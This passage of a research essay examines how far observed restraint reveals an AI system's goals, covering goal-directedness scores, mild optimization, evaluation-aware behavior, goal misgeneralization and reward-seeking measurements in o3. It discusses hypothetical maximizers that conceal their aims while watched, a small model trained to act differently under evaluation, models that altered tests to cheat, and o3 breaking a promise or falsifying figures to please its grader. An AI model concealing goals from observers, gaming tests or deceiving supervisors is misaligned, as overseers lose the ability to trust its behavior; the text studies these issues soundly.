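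With a third option, the same restraint can score zero. Suppose the machine can finish with 0, 10 or 20 clips and always chooses 10. A positive β predicts 20 more often than 10, and a negative β predicts 0 more often than 10. The best fit is therefore β = 0, which gives each option an equal chance, so the score for "number of clips" is 0. If any reward on the final number of clips is allowed, a reward for having exactly 10 predicts the choice perfectly, and the score is the maximum possible, log 3 (about 1.10).

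If the reward may also depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the policy-copying reward predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing which variables the reward may depend on, but then an agent whose goal involves some other variable can get a misleadingly low score. They describe the score as the evidence a set of variables provides, and say a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

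In their experiments, they computed scores for agents in a windy 4 × 10 grid with a cliff, first for the environment's actual reward and then for the best-fitting reward a neural network could find.

| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal except for errors at rate ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |

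Both optimal agents maximized fully, but the one with the easier goal scored less than half as much, because more policies do well when the goal is easy. Its score recovered when narrower rewards were allowed, since it always headed for the nearest goal squares. The agent in the last row would look almost aimless to an observer who tried only the actual reward. In theory, the best-fitting reward can't score below the actual one, but the 34.3 in the top row is below 37.8 because the network's search gives only a lower bound on the best score.

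### Testing language models against their own abilities

A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

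A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, chosen from a set of three, four or five. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The builders' average result was the best result within the model's abilities. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite random disturbances.

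They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when it estimated heights as part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable. All eight are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models.

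This test is better suited to detecting mildness than the other two, because the researchers set the goal and measure ability separately. But a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these could conflict with careful measurement. An agent that fully maximizes tower height minus a small penalty per measurement would also stop measuring early. It might even measure less in the larger task, where a more exact measurement matters only if it changes which blocks the agent picks.

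The abilities estimate also requires assuming that the model sees how the smaller tasks fit together and tries at least as hard on them as on the large one. If it held back equally on both, its measured ability would be too low and its score could still be 1.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in altered environments and on tasks with several goals. It also uses probes to try to read information from a model's internal activity. Researchers still have to decide which internal quantities would count as a goal.

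### Reading a low score

The table gives scores for several clip-makers that each choose once between staying and expanding. The entropy score is MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and a negative sign in the third column means the clip-maker does worse than chance. The ability score is Everitt and colleagues' measure, for a machine that can expand.

| Machine | Chance of expanding | Entropy score for "more clips" | Ability score for "more clips" | Entropy score for any reward on clips |
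|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of "exactly ten" | 0% | −0.69 | −1 | 0.69 |
| Satisficer of "more clips", threshold 8, considers staying first | 0% | −0.69 | −1 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer of "more clips", q = 0.2 | 25% | −0.13 | −0.5 | 0.13 |
| Satisficer of "more clips", threshold 15 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Maximizer of "more clips" | 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |

The satisficer with a threshold of 8 has the reward "more clips", but its scores for that reward are as low as those of a maximizer with a different goal. A low score for a particular reward is evidence that the agent isn't a competent maximizer of that reward, but it doesn't distinguish a mild optimizer from an agent with a different goal.

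The size of a low ability score means little by itself, because it depends partly on how well a random policy does. If the machine could choose again at every step, a random policy would soon expand and be worth about 18.2 under "more clips". The score for always staying would then fall from −1 to −10, although the machine's behavior would be the same.

If the reward can be any function of the number of clips, every machine that always makes the same choice gets the top score, including both satisficers. Only the quantilizer scores low, because it randomizes. A soft maximizer that expands 25% of the time would also score 0.13, as would a full maximizer that responds to a shock the observer doesn't record. So a planner can score low for every reward tried without being mild.

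## How much a record of mild behavior shows

A machine can stop at ten every time without being mild, but the record of stops is still some evidence of mildness. How strong this evidence is depends on which other explanations predict the same record and how likely they were to begin with.

### Five causes of the same restraint

In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) uses a cafeteria to explain how people can make the same choice for different reasons. A satisficer takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. An optimizer goes on to the end of the line, or stops when looking further no longer seems worthwhile. Both may leave with the same meal. So may a person with moderate wants, who can be a full optimizer because a modest meal is enough to satisfy them. Schmidtz therefore distinguishes moderation, which concerns what people want, from satisficing,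 which concerns how they pursue it.

A machine might also stop because it can't go further, or to look restrained while people are watching. That makes five causes of stopping at ten. The table gives an example of each and a change that would make that machine act differently.

| Cause | Example | Change | What the machine then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild planner | Satisficer of "more clips", threshold 8, considers staying first | It considers expanding first | Expands |
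| Satisfied reward | Maximizer of "exactly ten" | Its clip counter becomes unreliable | Uses wire to build better counters |
| Cost of going further | Maximizer of the toll reward | The toll drops from 801 to 799 | Expands |
| Lack of ability | Maximizer of "more clips" that hasn't worked out how to expand | Someone shows it how | Expands |
| Wish to look restrained | Maximizer of "more clips" that expects people to switch it off if they see it expand | It becomes sure that nobody is watching | Expands |

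In these examples, each change should affect only the machine in its own row, but real causes can combine. A machine that can't expand and is also avoiding detection will still stop at ten after someone shows it how to expand.

The prediction for a mild planner depends on the kind of mildness. If the human operators expanded 10% of the time instead of 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would expand half the time instead of a quarter, whichever option it considered first.

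An optimizer that faces a search cost can behave much like a satisficer with a threshold until the cost changes. Suppose each further search costs 2 and has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth 15. The expected gain is 1.5, which is less than the cost, so an optimizer stops. If the cost falls to 1, the optimizer starts searching again, but a satisficer that has met its threshold doesn't.

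Satisficing can also be part of a larger effort to maximize. Schmidtz's example is a house hunter who takes the first satisfactory house because further searching would take time needed for other goals. Similarly, a machine might satisfice about clips because it is maximizing the factory's profit. It would then stay mild about clips only as long as extra clips added little to profit.

Penalizing a machine for its side effects doesn't make it mild. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the idea, describes a machine told to paint one car pink while changing as little else as possible. If it optimizes hard, it will try to drive the measured side effects as close to zero as it can. A mild machine would get them fairly low and stop. Both might leave one pink car and an otherwise undisturbed street, but the hard optimizer is more likely to exploit a flaw in how people measure side effects.

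### Fifty stops at ten

Suppose an observer considers four explanations before seeing the clip-maker work. The machine may be a mild optimizer, here the satisficer that considers staying first. It may be a maximizer of "exactly ten". It may be a concealing maximizer, which would make more clips but holds back when people observe it. Or it may be a plain clip maximizer, which expands whenever it can. The observer then watches fifty batches, and the machine stops at ten every time.

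To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the record if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of fifty stops | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild optimizer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Maximizer of "exactly ten" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Concealing maximizer | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |
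| Plain clip maximizer | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The restraint has raised the probability of a mild optimizer from 0.25 to 0.42, so it is evidence of mildness. But it has also raised the probability of the concealing maximizer by the same factor, 1/0.6. After the fiftieth batch, the mild optimizer is still 2.5 times as likely as the concealing maximizer, as it was before the first.

The first stop rules out the plain maximizer. The other 49 add no evidence, because the three remaining explanations all predict them with certainty. For the same reason, another thousand batches under the same conditions wouldn't help distinguish between those three.

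The record is more useful to someone who only wants to know if the wire is safe. It lowers the chance that the machine would expand when nobody was watching from 50% (10% + 40%) before the first batch to 17% afterwards, even though a full maximizer of one kind or another is still more likely than a mild optimizer.

Perfect restraint can even be evidence against a mild optimizer. If the mild optimizer were the quantilizer that expands 25% of the time, its chance of stopping in all fifty batches would be 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. Given that record, the probability of the quantilizer would be close to zero, with about 71% for the maximizer of "exactly ten" and 29% for the concealing maximizer.

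The final probabilities also depend on the priors. An observer who started with 0.40 for the concealing maximizer and 0.10 for the plain one would finish with 44% for concealment and 28% for mildness. The machine's behavior can't show which observer had the better priors. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that the calculation requires some prior over planners.

An observer can learn more from a different kind of test than from many repetitions. Suppose the observer arranges one more batch in which a concealing maximizer would have a 90% chance of believing itself unobserved. If the machine stops again, the concealing maximizer's share falls from 17% to 2%. The mild optimizer and the maximizer of "exactly ten" rise to 49% each, and the observer needs another test to tell them apart, such as getting the machine to consider expanding first.

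Training can filter machines the way the fifty batches did. Suppose engineers keep adjusting the clip-maker until it stops at ten. This removes whatever made it expand during training, but it doesn't favor one reason for stopping over another. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this argument about AI systems. A system that wants a high score, one that wants to gain power later, and one with habits that happened to score well can all behave identically in training and very differently once in use. The post says its model leaves out important influences on motives, including the system's own reflection, so equal performance in training doesn't make the three equally likely.

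### The alignment verifiability theorem

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the problem. A test regime E fixes a finite set of histories that the evaluator can observe. A hypothesis θ about the agent's aims determines the agent's policy, which may depend on the history and on a cue z that carries some information about whether the agent is being tested. Two hypotheses are behaviorally equivalent under E if every possible set of test results has the same probability under both. A hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

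The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior only on a finite set of histories.
- Some of the possible policies depend on the cue.
- Two hypotheses predict the same behavior on every tested history and different behavior on some untested one.

It concludes that no test within the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of a test history is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves, the agent's actions and the cue. These are the same under both hypotheses, so each test result is equally likely under both.

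The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro defends it by arguing that a finite test doesn't settle how an agent behaves elsewhere unless something else restricts that behavior, which seems right. The proof doesn't need the second assumption. Suppose one clip-maker always stops at ten clips and another expands only in factories with blue walls. Engineers who test both in a white factory can't tell them apart, even though neither machine can recognize a test.

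Armstrong and Mindermann's older result is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Santos-Grueiro's two hypotheses predict different behavior in some situations, so an observer who could see every history could tell them apart. This difference in behavior also makes his ambiguity more urgent for safety. A satisficer and a maximizer with the same complete policy will treat the wire the same way, but a machine that stops only during tests will treat it differently from one that always stops.

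What the paper adds is a limit on how much behavior can change between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest possible difference between the probability of an action during testing and its probability in use. I(Z; R) is the information that the agent's observations Z give about which regime R it is in, measured with natural logarithms and assuming both regimes are equally likely. The agent's actions can depend on the regime only through its observations, so they can't carry more information about it than the observations do.

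Suppose the clip-maker's only clue to whether it is being tested is a lamp that is right 60% of the time. The lamp gives it about 0.020 units of information, so the bound on V is about 0.20. A machine that expands whenever the lamp indicates no test would expand in 40% of tests and 60% of the time in use, which is almost exactly the largest difference the bound allows. If the lamp were right only half the time, the machine would have to be equally likely to expand in tests and in use.

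This bound lets an observer predict behavior without knowing the planner or the reward. But Z has to include everything the agent observes. If the agent has more wire available in use than it had in testing, the amount of wire is a clue to the regime, and the bound becomes loose. Santos-Grueiro's follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), bounds the change in behavior by how much information about the regime is in the internal representations that drive decisions. The paper also trains language models to make less of that information available, which reduced regime-dependent failures by different amounts in different models.

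### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a 10 × 10 grid containing lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the bridge. In use, they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each regime, the failure rates were:

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
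|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The result follows from how Santos-Grueiro built the agents, so it shows what the theorem means and doesn't add evidence for it.

The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to give a refusal label when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation, and a compliance label when told that it was in use. It gave the right label every time on new prompts with the same instructions.

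When the instructions were reworded, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials, a drop of 84 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro treats this drop as a measure of how little the original test revealed about the model's policy. But the model gave neither label in two thirds of the trials, so most of the drop came from broken formatting rather than a switch to the other policy. In the 960 trials where it did give a label, it chose refusal 959 times, whichever regime the instructions described.

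The experiment shows that a small model can learn to behave differently under evaluation. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence that a bias toward simple policies won't prevent such behavior. The bias doesn't prevent it when someone trains for that behavior directly, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that good behavior in tests implies deception, or that tests are useless.

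### Conditions that tests rarely include

A machine's record can mislead even if the machine is hiding nothing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. If the dangerous condition occurs in a share ε of tests, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m.

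If the clip-maker expands only in a condition that comes up in one test in 1,000, an observer who runs 50 tests has about a 95% chance of never seeing it expand. The observer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it expand at least once.

Srivastava also proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of the risk. If the condition occurs with probability δ in use and raises the expected harm by L, the worst-case expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. With fifty tests, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.12, so no method of analyzing those fifty results can guarantee a smaller expected error.

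An observer who chooses each test based on earlier results may not do much better. If the condition is hidden at random among the possible inputs, fifty chosen tests still have at most a 5% chance of finding it. But such a condition is also expected to be rare in use, so this version of the bound is only about 0.0002. For a condition to be both hard for testers to find and common in use, testing has to differ from use in some way. Srivastava's example is an environment with a secret key that the testers lack. For the concealing clip-maker, the difference could be just the presence of people with clipboards.

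### Judging people by their conduct

One might object that this reasoning would also count against judging people's characters from their conduct, which we do all the time and often well. If a colleague has had the keys to the cash box for twenty years and never taken anything, it would be odd to say that this record supports honesty and patient dishonesty equally.

People start with shared assumptions about one another. In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that from a young age people assume others choose actions to get the most reward for the least cost. *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015) applies the idea to how children explain other people's choices. This is a normative assumption about the planner, and it probably works well because people are built alike. It would be less reliable for a satisficing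 machine.

People also see one another in varied situations. The colleague has had bad weeks, debts, and afternoons alone in the office. Twenty years of behavior in such situations is far stronger evidence than twenty years of supervised counting, for the same reason that one unobserved batch was stronger evidence than fifty observed ones.

People can pretend only so well. Suppose a concealing clip-maker also slips, and expands in 2% of observed batches. Its chance of getting through fifty batches without expanding is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so fifty mild batches lower the probability that the agent is a concealing clip-maker to about 7%, compared with 17% if it would never slip. If it would slip in 10% of batches, the probability falls to 0.1%. Repeated mild behavior is therefore good evidence against a pretender that sometimes slips, but no evidence against one that never does. Santos-Grueiro's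 language model slipped with reworded instructions but not with familiar ones, so even a small change in the test could have made an evaluator suspicious.

People give less credit for good conduct that others can see. In *Virtue Discounting*, Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) ran 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants, who read about a woman doing things such as donating blood or dividing food fairly. Participants rated her as less virtuous if she acted in public, largely because they thought that public actors had less principled motives. The effect was stronger for generosity than for fairness. The experiments did not test whether these judgments were correct, but they suggest that people treat a wish for a good reputation as a rival explanation for good conduct.

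People also tend to explain behavior by a person's character even when the situation accounts for it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) discuss this tendency, called the correspondence bias. In the classic experiments, people inferred an author's attitudes from a text even when they knew the author had been told which position to take. Many later experiments found the same tendency. Someone with this bias would tend to call a clip-maker restrained even if it could not reach the wire.

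So conduct can reveal character, as the objection says, but only to an observer who also has these other sources of knowledge. Someone observing an unfamiliar machine may have none of them.

### What restraint refutes

Fifty stops refute one specific description of the clip-maker, in which it maximizes the number of clips, cares enough about the future, knows how to expand, would lose nothing by expanding and expects no bad consequences if people see it expand. This description is worth ruling out because its reward is very simple and an engineer could easily install it by mistake.

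The refutation is only as strong as the evidence for the other parts of the machine's description, such as its ability to expand. Suppose a quarter of the plain maximizer's prior probability, or 0.10, belongs to machines that can't work out how to expand. These also stop at ten every time, so after fifty stops their probability is 0.10/0.70, or 14%. If engineers then inspect the machine and confirm that it could have expanded, they rule out this explanation, and the probabilities of the others return to 42%, 42% and 17%.

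Restraint alone doesn't rule out the reward "more clips", because the concealing maximizer has that reward and still shows restraint. It differs from the plain maximizer only in what it expects to happen. With γ = 0.9, expanding is worth only 1 if people immediately switch the machine off, while staying forever is worth 10. Waiting fifty steps until the observers leave and then expanding is worth about 10.05, so a maximizer that understands its situation will wait.

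The priors therefore depend on how well the machine understands its observers. A machine that understands little about them is more likely to be a plain maximizer than a concealing one, so its restraint rules out much of the prior probability. If it understands them well enough that every clip maximizer would conceal itself, the 50% prior for clip maximizers goes entirely to concealing ones. Seeing the machine stop fifty times then leaves the probabilities unchanged, at 25% for a mild optimizer, 25% for a maximizer of "exactly ten" and 50% for a clip maximizer waiting for the observers to leave.

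## Experiments that tell apart goals with the same observed behavior

An experimenter has to change a machine's conditions to separate explanations that predict the same behavior under the current ones, because watching for longer won't help. Several groups have done this with neural networks. Engineers train a network with a reward rather than writing a goal into it, so it may learn to pursue something they didn't intend that earned the same reward in training.

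### Moving the coin

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin and an agent whose goal was to run right would have behaved identically.

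Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places and changed nothing else. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin may not show whether it seeks the coin, because an agent that runs right often hits it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The agent didn't seek out the coin. It may have done better than the baseline because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

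The agent's goal might also have been to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right all 114 times it got there, which counts against a goal of reaching the wall and staying. Other goals could still fit this behavior, but "move right" predicted it.

They found similar results in mazes:

| Reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
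|---|---|---|
| Cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the corner |
| A yellow line in a random place | The maze had a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

Training did not determine whether color or shape mattered, so the second test shows only which feature the network tended to favor.

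The third is closest to the clip-maker. Each chest takes one key, so an agent whose only goal is to open chests needs no more keys than there are chests. While keys were scarce, "collect as many keys as possible" and "collect as many keys as you need" led to much the same behavior. An observer could tell them apart only once keys were plentiful, when the agent kept collecting keys after it had enough.

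### Making the revealing levels common

The simplest way to prevent goal misgeneralization is to include training situations where the goals call for different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in the cheese maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around that corner.

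In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few training levels that distinguish two goals may not be enough to teach the intended one. Suppose a mouse's total reward in a maze is always between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in those mazes and misses at most 1 unit of reward in each of the others, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training only gets that close to the best average, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse could miss nearly all the available reward.

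One remedy is to let an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result, a shortfall called regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps showing it mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

The guarantee has a short proof. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that, the mouse's regret is at most ε in every maze. Its average regret is then at most ε for any mixture of mazes, including a mixture of mazes that were very rare in training.

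Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze tasks. In two of them, an agent trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of those levels separated the goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The best adversary, which edited levels and used the highest possible score in each, prevented the failure in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 in the original mixture separated the goals.

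In the task with keys and chests, a less well-informed adversary did worse than choosing levels at random. It estimated the highest possible score from the agent's own best attempts. The agent rarely got a high score by chance when chests were scarce, so the adversary underestimated how far the agent fell short of the highest possible score.

To use this method on the clip-maker, engineers would need to let the adversary change whatever distinguishes the intended goal from others the machine might have learned. Suppose they train the machine to make ten clips, but every tray holds exactly ten. The machine might learn to fill the tray instead. An adversary could expose this only if it could change the size of the tray, not just the wire. The engineers' reward would also have to be correct for the unusual trays, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

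The agent in *CoinRun* continued to learn in levels where the coin was in a different place, without receiving any information about reward there. The paper reports that the agent learned to pursue the coin. An agent can at least learn from unrewarded levels that two features it had always seen together can occur separately.

It is still hard to predict which goal a network will learn. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave the same further training on insecure code to versions of a language model saved at different points in its initial training. In earlier work, such training had made models behave badly on unrelated questions. Here it made some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly from one saved version to another. The training data alone were therefore not enough to predict the result.

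### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A version of the CoinRun problem arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. A grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers. A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

To tell whether a model is trying to score well with the grader or to do what the developers want, an experimenter needs a case where the model believes that these goals require different behavior. More samples from cases where it believes they require the same behavior don't help.

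Stating in the prompt that the grader's and developers' preferences conflict may not work, because the model can recognize a test. In one example, a model inferred that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.

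They made two copies of the same model. One learned from the documents that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learned the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how a model responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The measure is

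(rate of single quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate of single quotes when the leadership wants them)

A model that favors single quotes regardless of the grader or the leadership uses them equally often in both copies, so it scores 0. A model that follows the grader scores above 0, and one that follows the leadership scores below 0.

Setting the two parties' preferences against each other turned out to be necessary. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught models about only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style while still trying to please the leadership. A model can't make that inference if the documents say that the leadership wants the opposite.

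To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model, which is plausible. They also admit that if the method found nothing in an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents hadn't worked.

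They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, the leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

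Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it then turned out to need the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
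| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar difference appeared when the model had to report figures it could falsify.

The difference between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the original did, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. That could lower both rates, but it wouldn't explain why the difference was so much larger in the late version.

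The method also responded to a known change in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by altering the tests. After this training, the average shift toward the grader's preference on one measure of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### What the belief test assumes about the planner

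The belief test assumes that the model recalls its beliefs while it works and that they affect its choices. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often answer direct questions about the documents but didn't always use the information in their tasks. A model whose goal was to please its grader would score 0 if it didn't recall what the grader liked.

It also assumes that the documents change only the targeted beliefs, not the model's goals or the rest of its planner. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the original and retrained models broadly on unrelated tasks. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* gives a reason for caution, since it reports that the same training affected different versions of a model in opposite ways. But the small changes in the comparisons without the grader suggest that the later versions of o3 weren't just more responsive to documents in general.

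A third assumption is that the model tries to satisfy the party it cares about. Suppose a model didn't care about the grader but wanted to defy users, the leadership and European law equally. In every comparison between the grader and another party, defying that party would mean doing what the grader wanted. In every other comparison, the model's motives to defy the two parties would cancel out. It would therefore produce the same pattern as a model that wanted to please the grader. As with the minimizer, only an assumption about the planner rules out this possibility.

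We could use the same method on a clip-maker that can learn from documents. One copy would learn that its inspectors want ten clips and its owners want more, and the second would learn that its owners want ten and its inspectors want more. If the machine stops at ten to please its inspectors, the second copy would expand. If it is a satisficer that considers staying at ten first, or a maximizer of "exactly ten", both copies would stay at ten, as long as it doesn't care what inspectors or owners want. The test therefore couldn't distinguish the satisficer from the maximizer.

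### Whether early moderation lasts

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small language models from 2024, on tasks where more isn't always better. Each model played four simulations ten times each, with 100 steps per run. It received the rules, the full history and the reward for each of its actions.

In one simulation, two models each had to keep a level near a target. At each step, the model chose how much to add, and random changes also moved the level up or down. The model gained 1 point for every unit it added, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target for all 100 steps.

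They did much worse with two independent levels. The table follows one of the two levels in three of GPT-4o mini's runs.

| Run | Early in the run | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | 3 above target at step 5 | 131 above at step 100 |
| Trial 4 | 1 above target at step 41 | 232 above at step 96 |
| Trial 6 | 3 above target at step 7 | 10,984 above at step 99 |

In another simulation, the model divided ten units between two totals at each step. Returns shrank as a total grew, and imbalance between the totals brought a penalty. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first but gave all ten to the same total from the eleventh step onward. By the last step, those ten units earned about 0.9 when they would have earned about 6.3 in the other total, and the penalty for imbalance was 460 per step. Telling the models that they needed to balance the totals improved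 their results but didn't prevent such failures.

So when the model started out moderate, it often stayed that way if it had one level to control, but much less reliably if it had two objectives. Some runs succeeded throughout. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate the failures and give no overall rates, and the results may not apply to current models.

The details suggest a weaker conclusion than Pihlakas and Kuriakose's claim that the failures resemble runaway maximization and not mere confusion. The rules set no upper limit on how much the model could add to a level, so an agent maximizing only the reward for adding would have chosen an enormous number immediately. In trial 6, GPT-4o mini instead added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 on successive steps, seemingly continuing a number pattern.

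Repetition can also look like a desire for more because the models could add to a level but not subtract from it. In the version with one level, random changes lowered it by 1 per step on average, so a model that added 5 at every step out of habit would raise it by about 400 over 100 steps. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list such self-imitation as one of four possible causes, along with a default tendency to maximize, difficulty balancing several objectives, and a gradual change in the model's internal state.

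Habit can also look like restraint. In a third simulation, the model harvested a resource that grew back to a maximum of 20 units. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units at the end, while the stock stayed at 20. According to the growth formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the stock. Judging by the stock alone, an observer could have mistaken this habit for prudence.

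Moderation could also fail because agents generally become less reliable over long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects that an agent's success rate would fall from 42% on 8-step tasks to 24% on 100-step tasks. Length and complexity together might explain the *BioBlue* results, but length alone doesn't, since the same models controlled a single level for 100 steps.

### Stopping too late and stopping too soon

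Other experiments let a model decide when it has searched enough. *SimulCost* (2026) asked language models to find settings that made physics simulations accurate enough without using too much computation. In some runs, a model reached the required accuracy early but kept looking for the best settings, although its instructions said that every attempt added to the computation used. Experts who read the logs classed this as a misunderstanding of the instructions, although it looks like the behavior of a maximizer that won't settle for "good enough". In other runs, models stopped too soon because they treated reaching the required accuracy as the only sign of success.

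*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tried to separate ability from preference in models that had to choose a series of experiments. The models tended to stick with options that already looked good instead of exploring, so an observer who saw only their choices might have taken them for satisficers. The experimenters varied how much chemical information the prompt gave while keeping the task the same. They also gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty, which only partly corrected their lack of exploration. The paper concludes that the models explored too little because they lacked the skill, not because they preferred familiar options.

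### A goal, a planner or a better prediction

Moving the coin helped Langosco and colleagues predict the agent's behavior better and ruled out a simple desire for coins, but it didn't identify the agent's goal. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not a coin was there, but the actor ran through the wall when it could. We could say that the agent wanted to run right and did so well, or that it wanted to be at the wall and kept overshooting. These are two decompositions of the same policy, and even looking inside the agent didn't show which was right.

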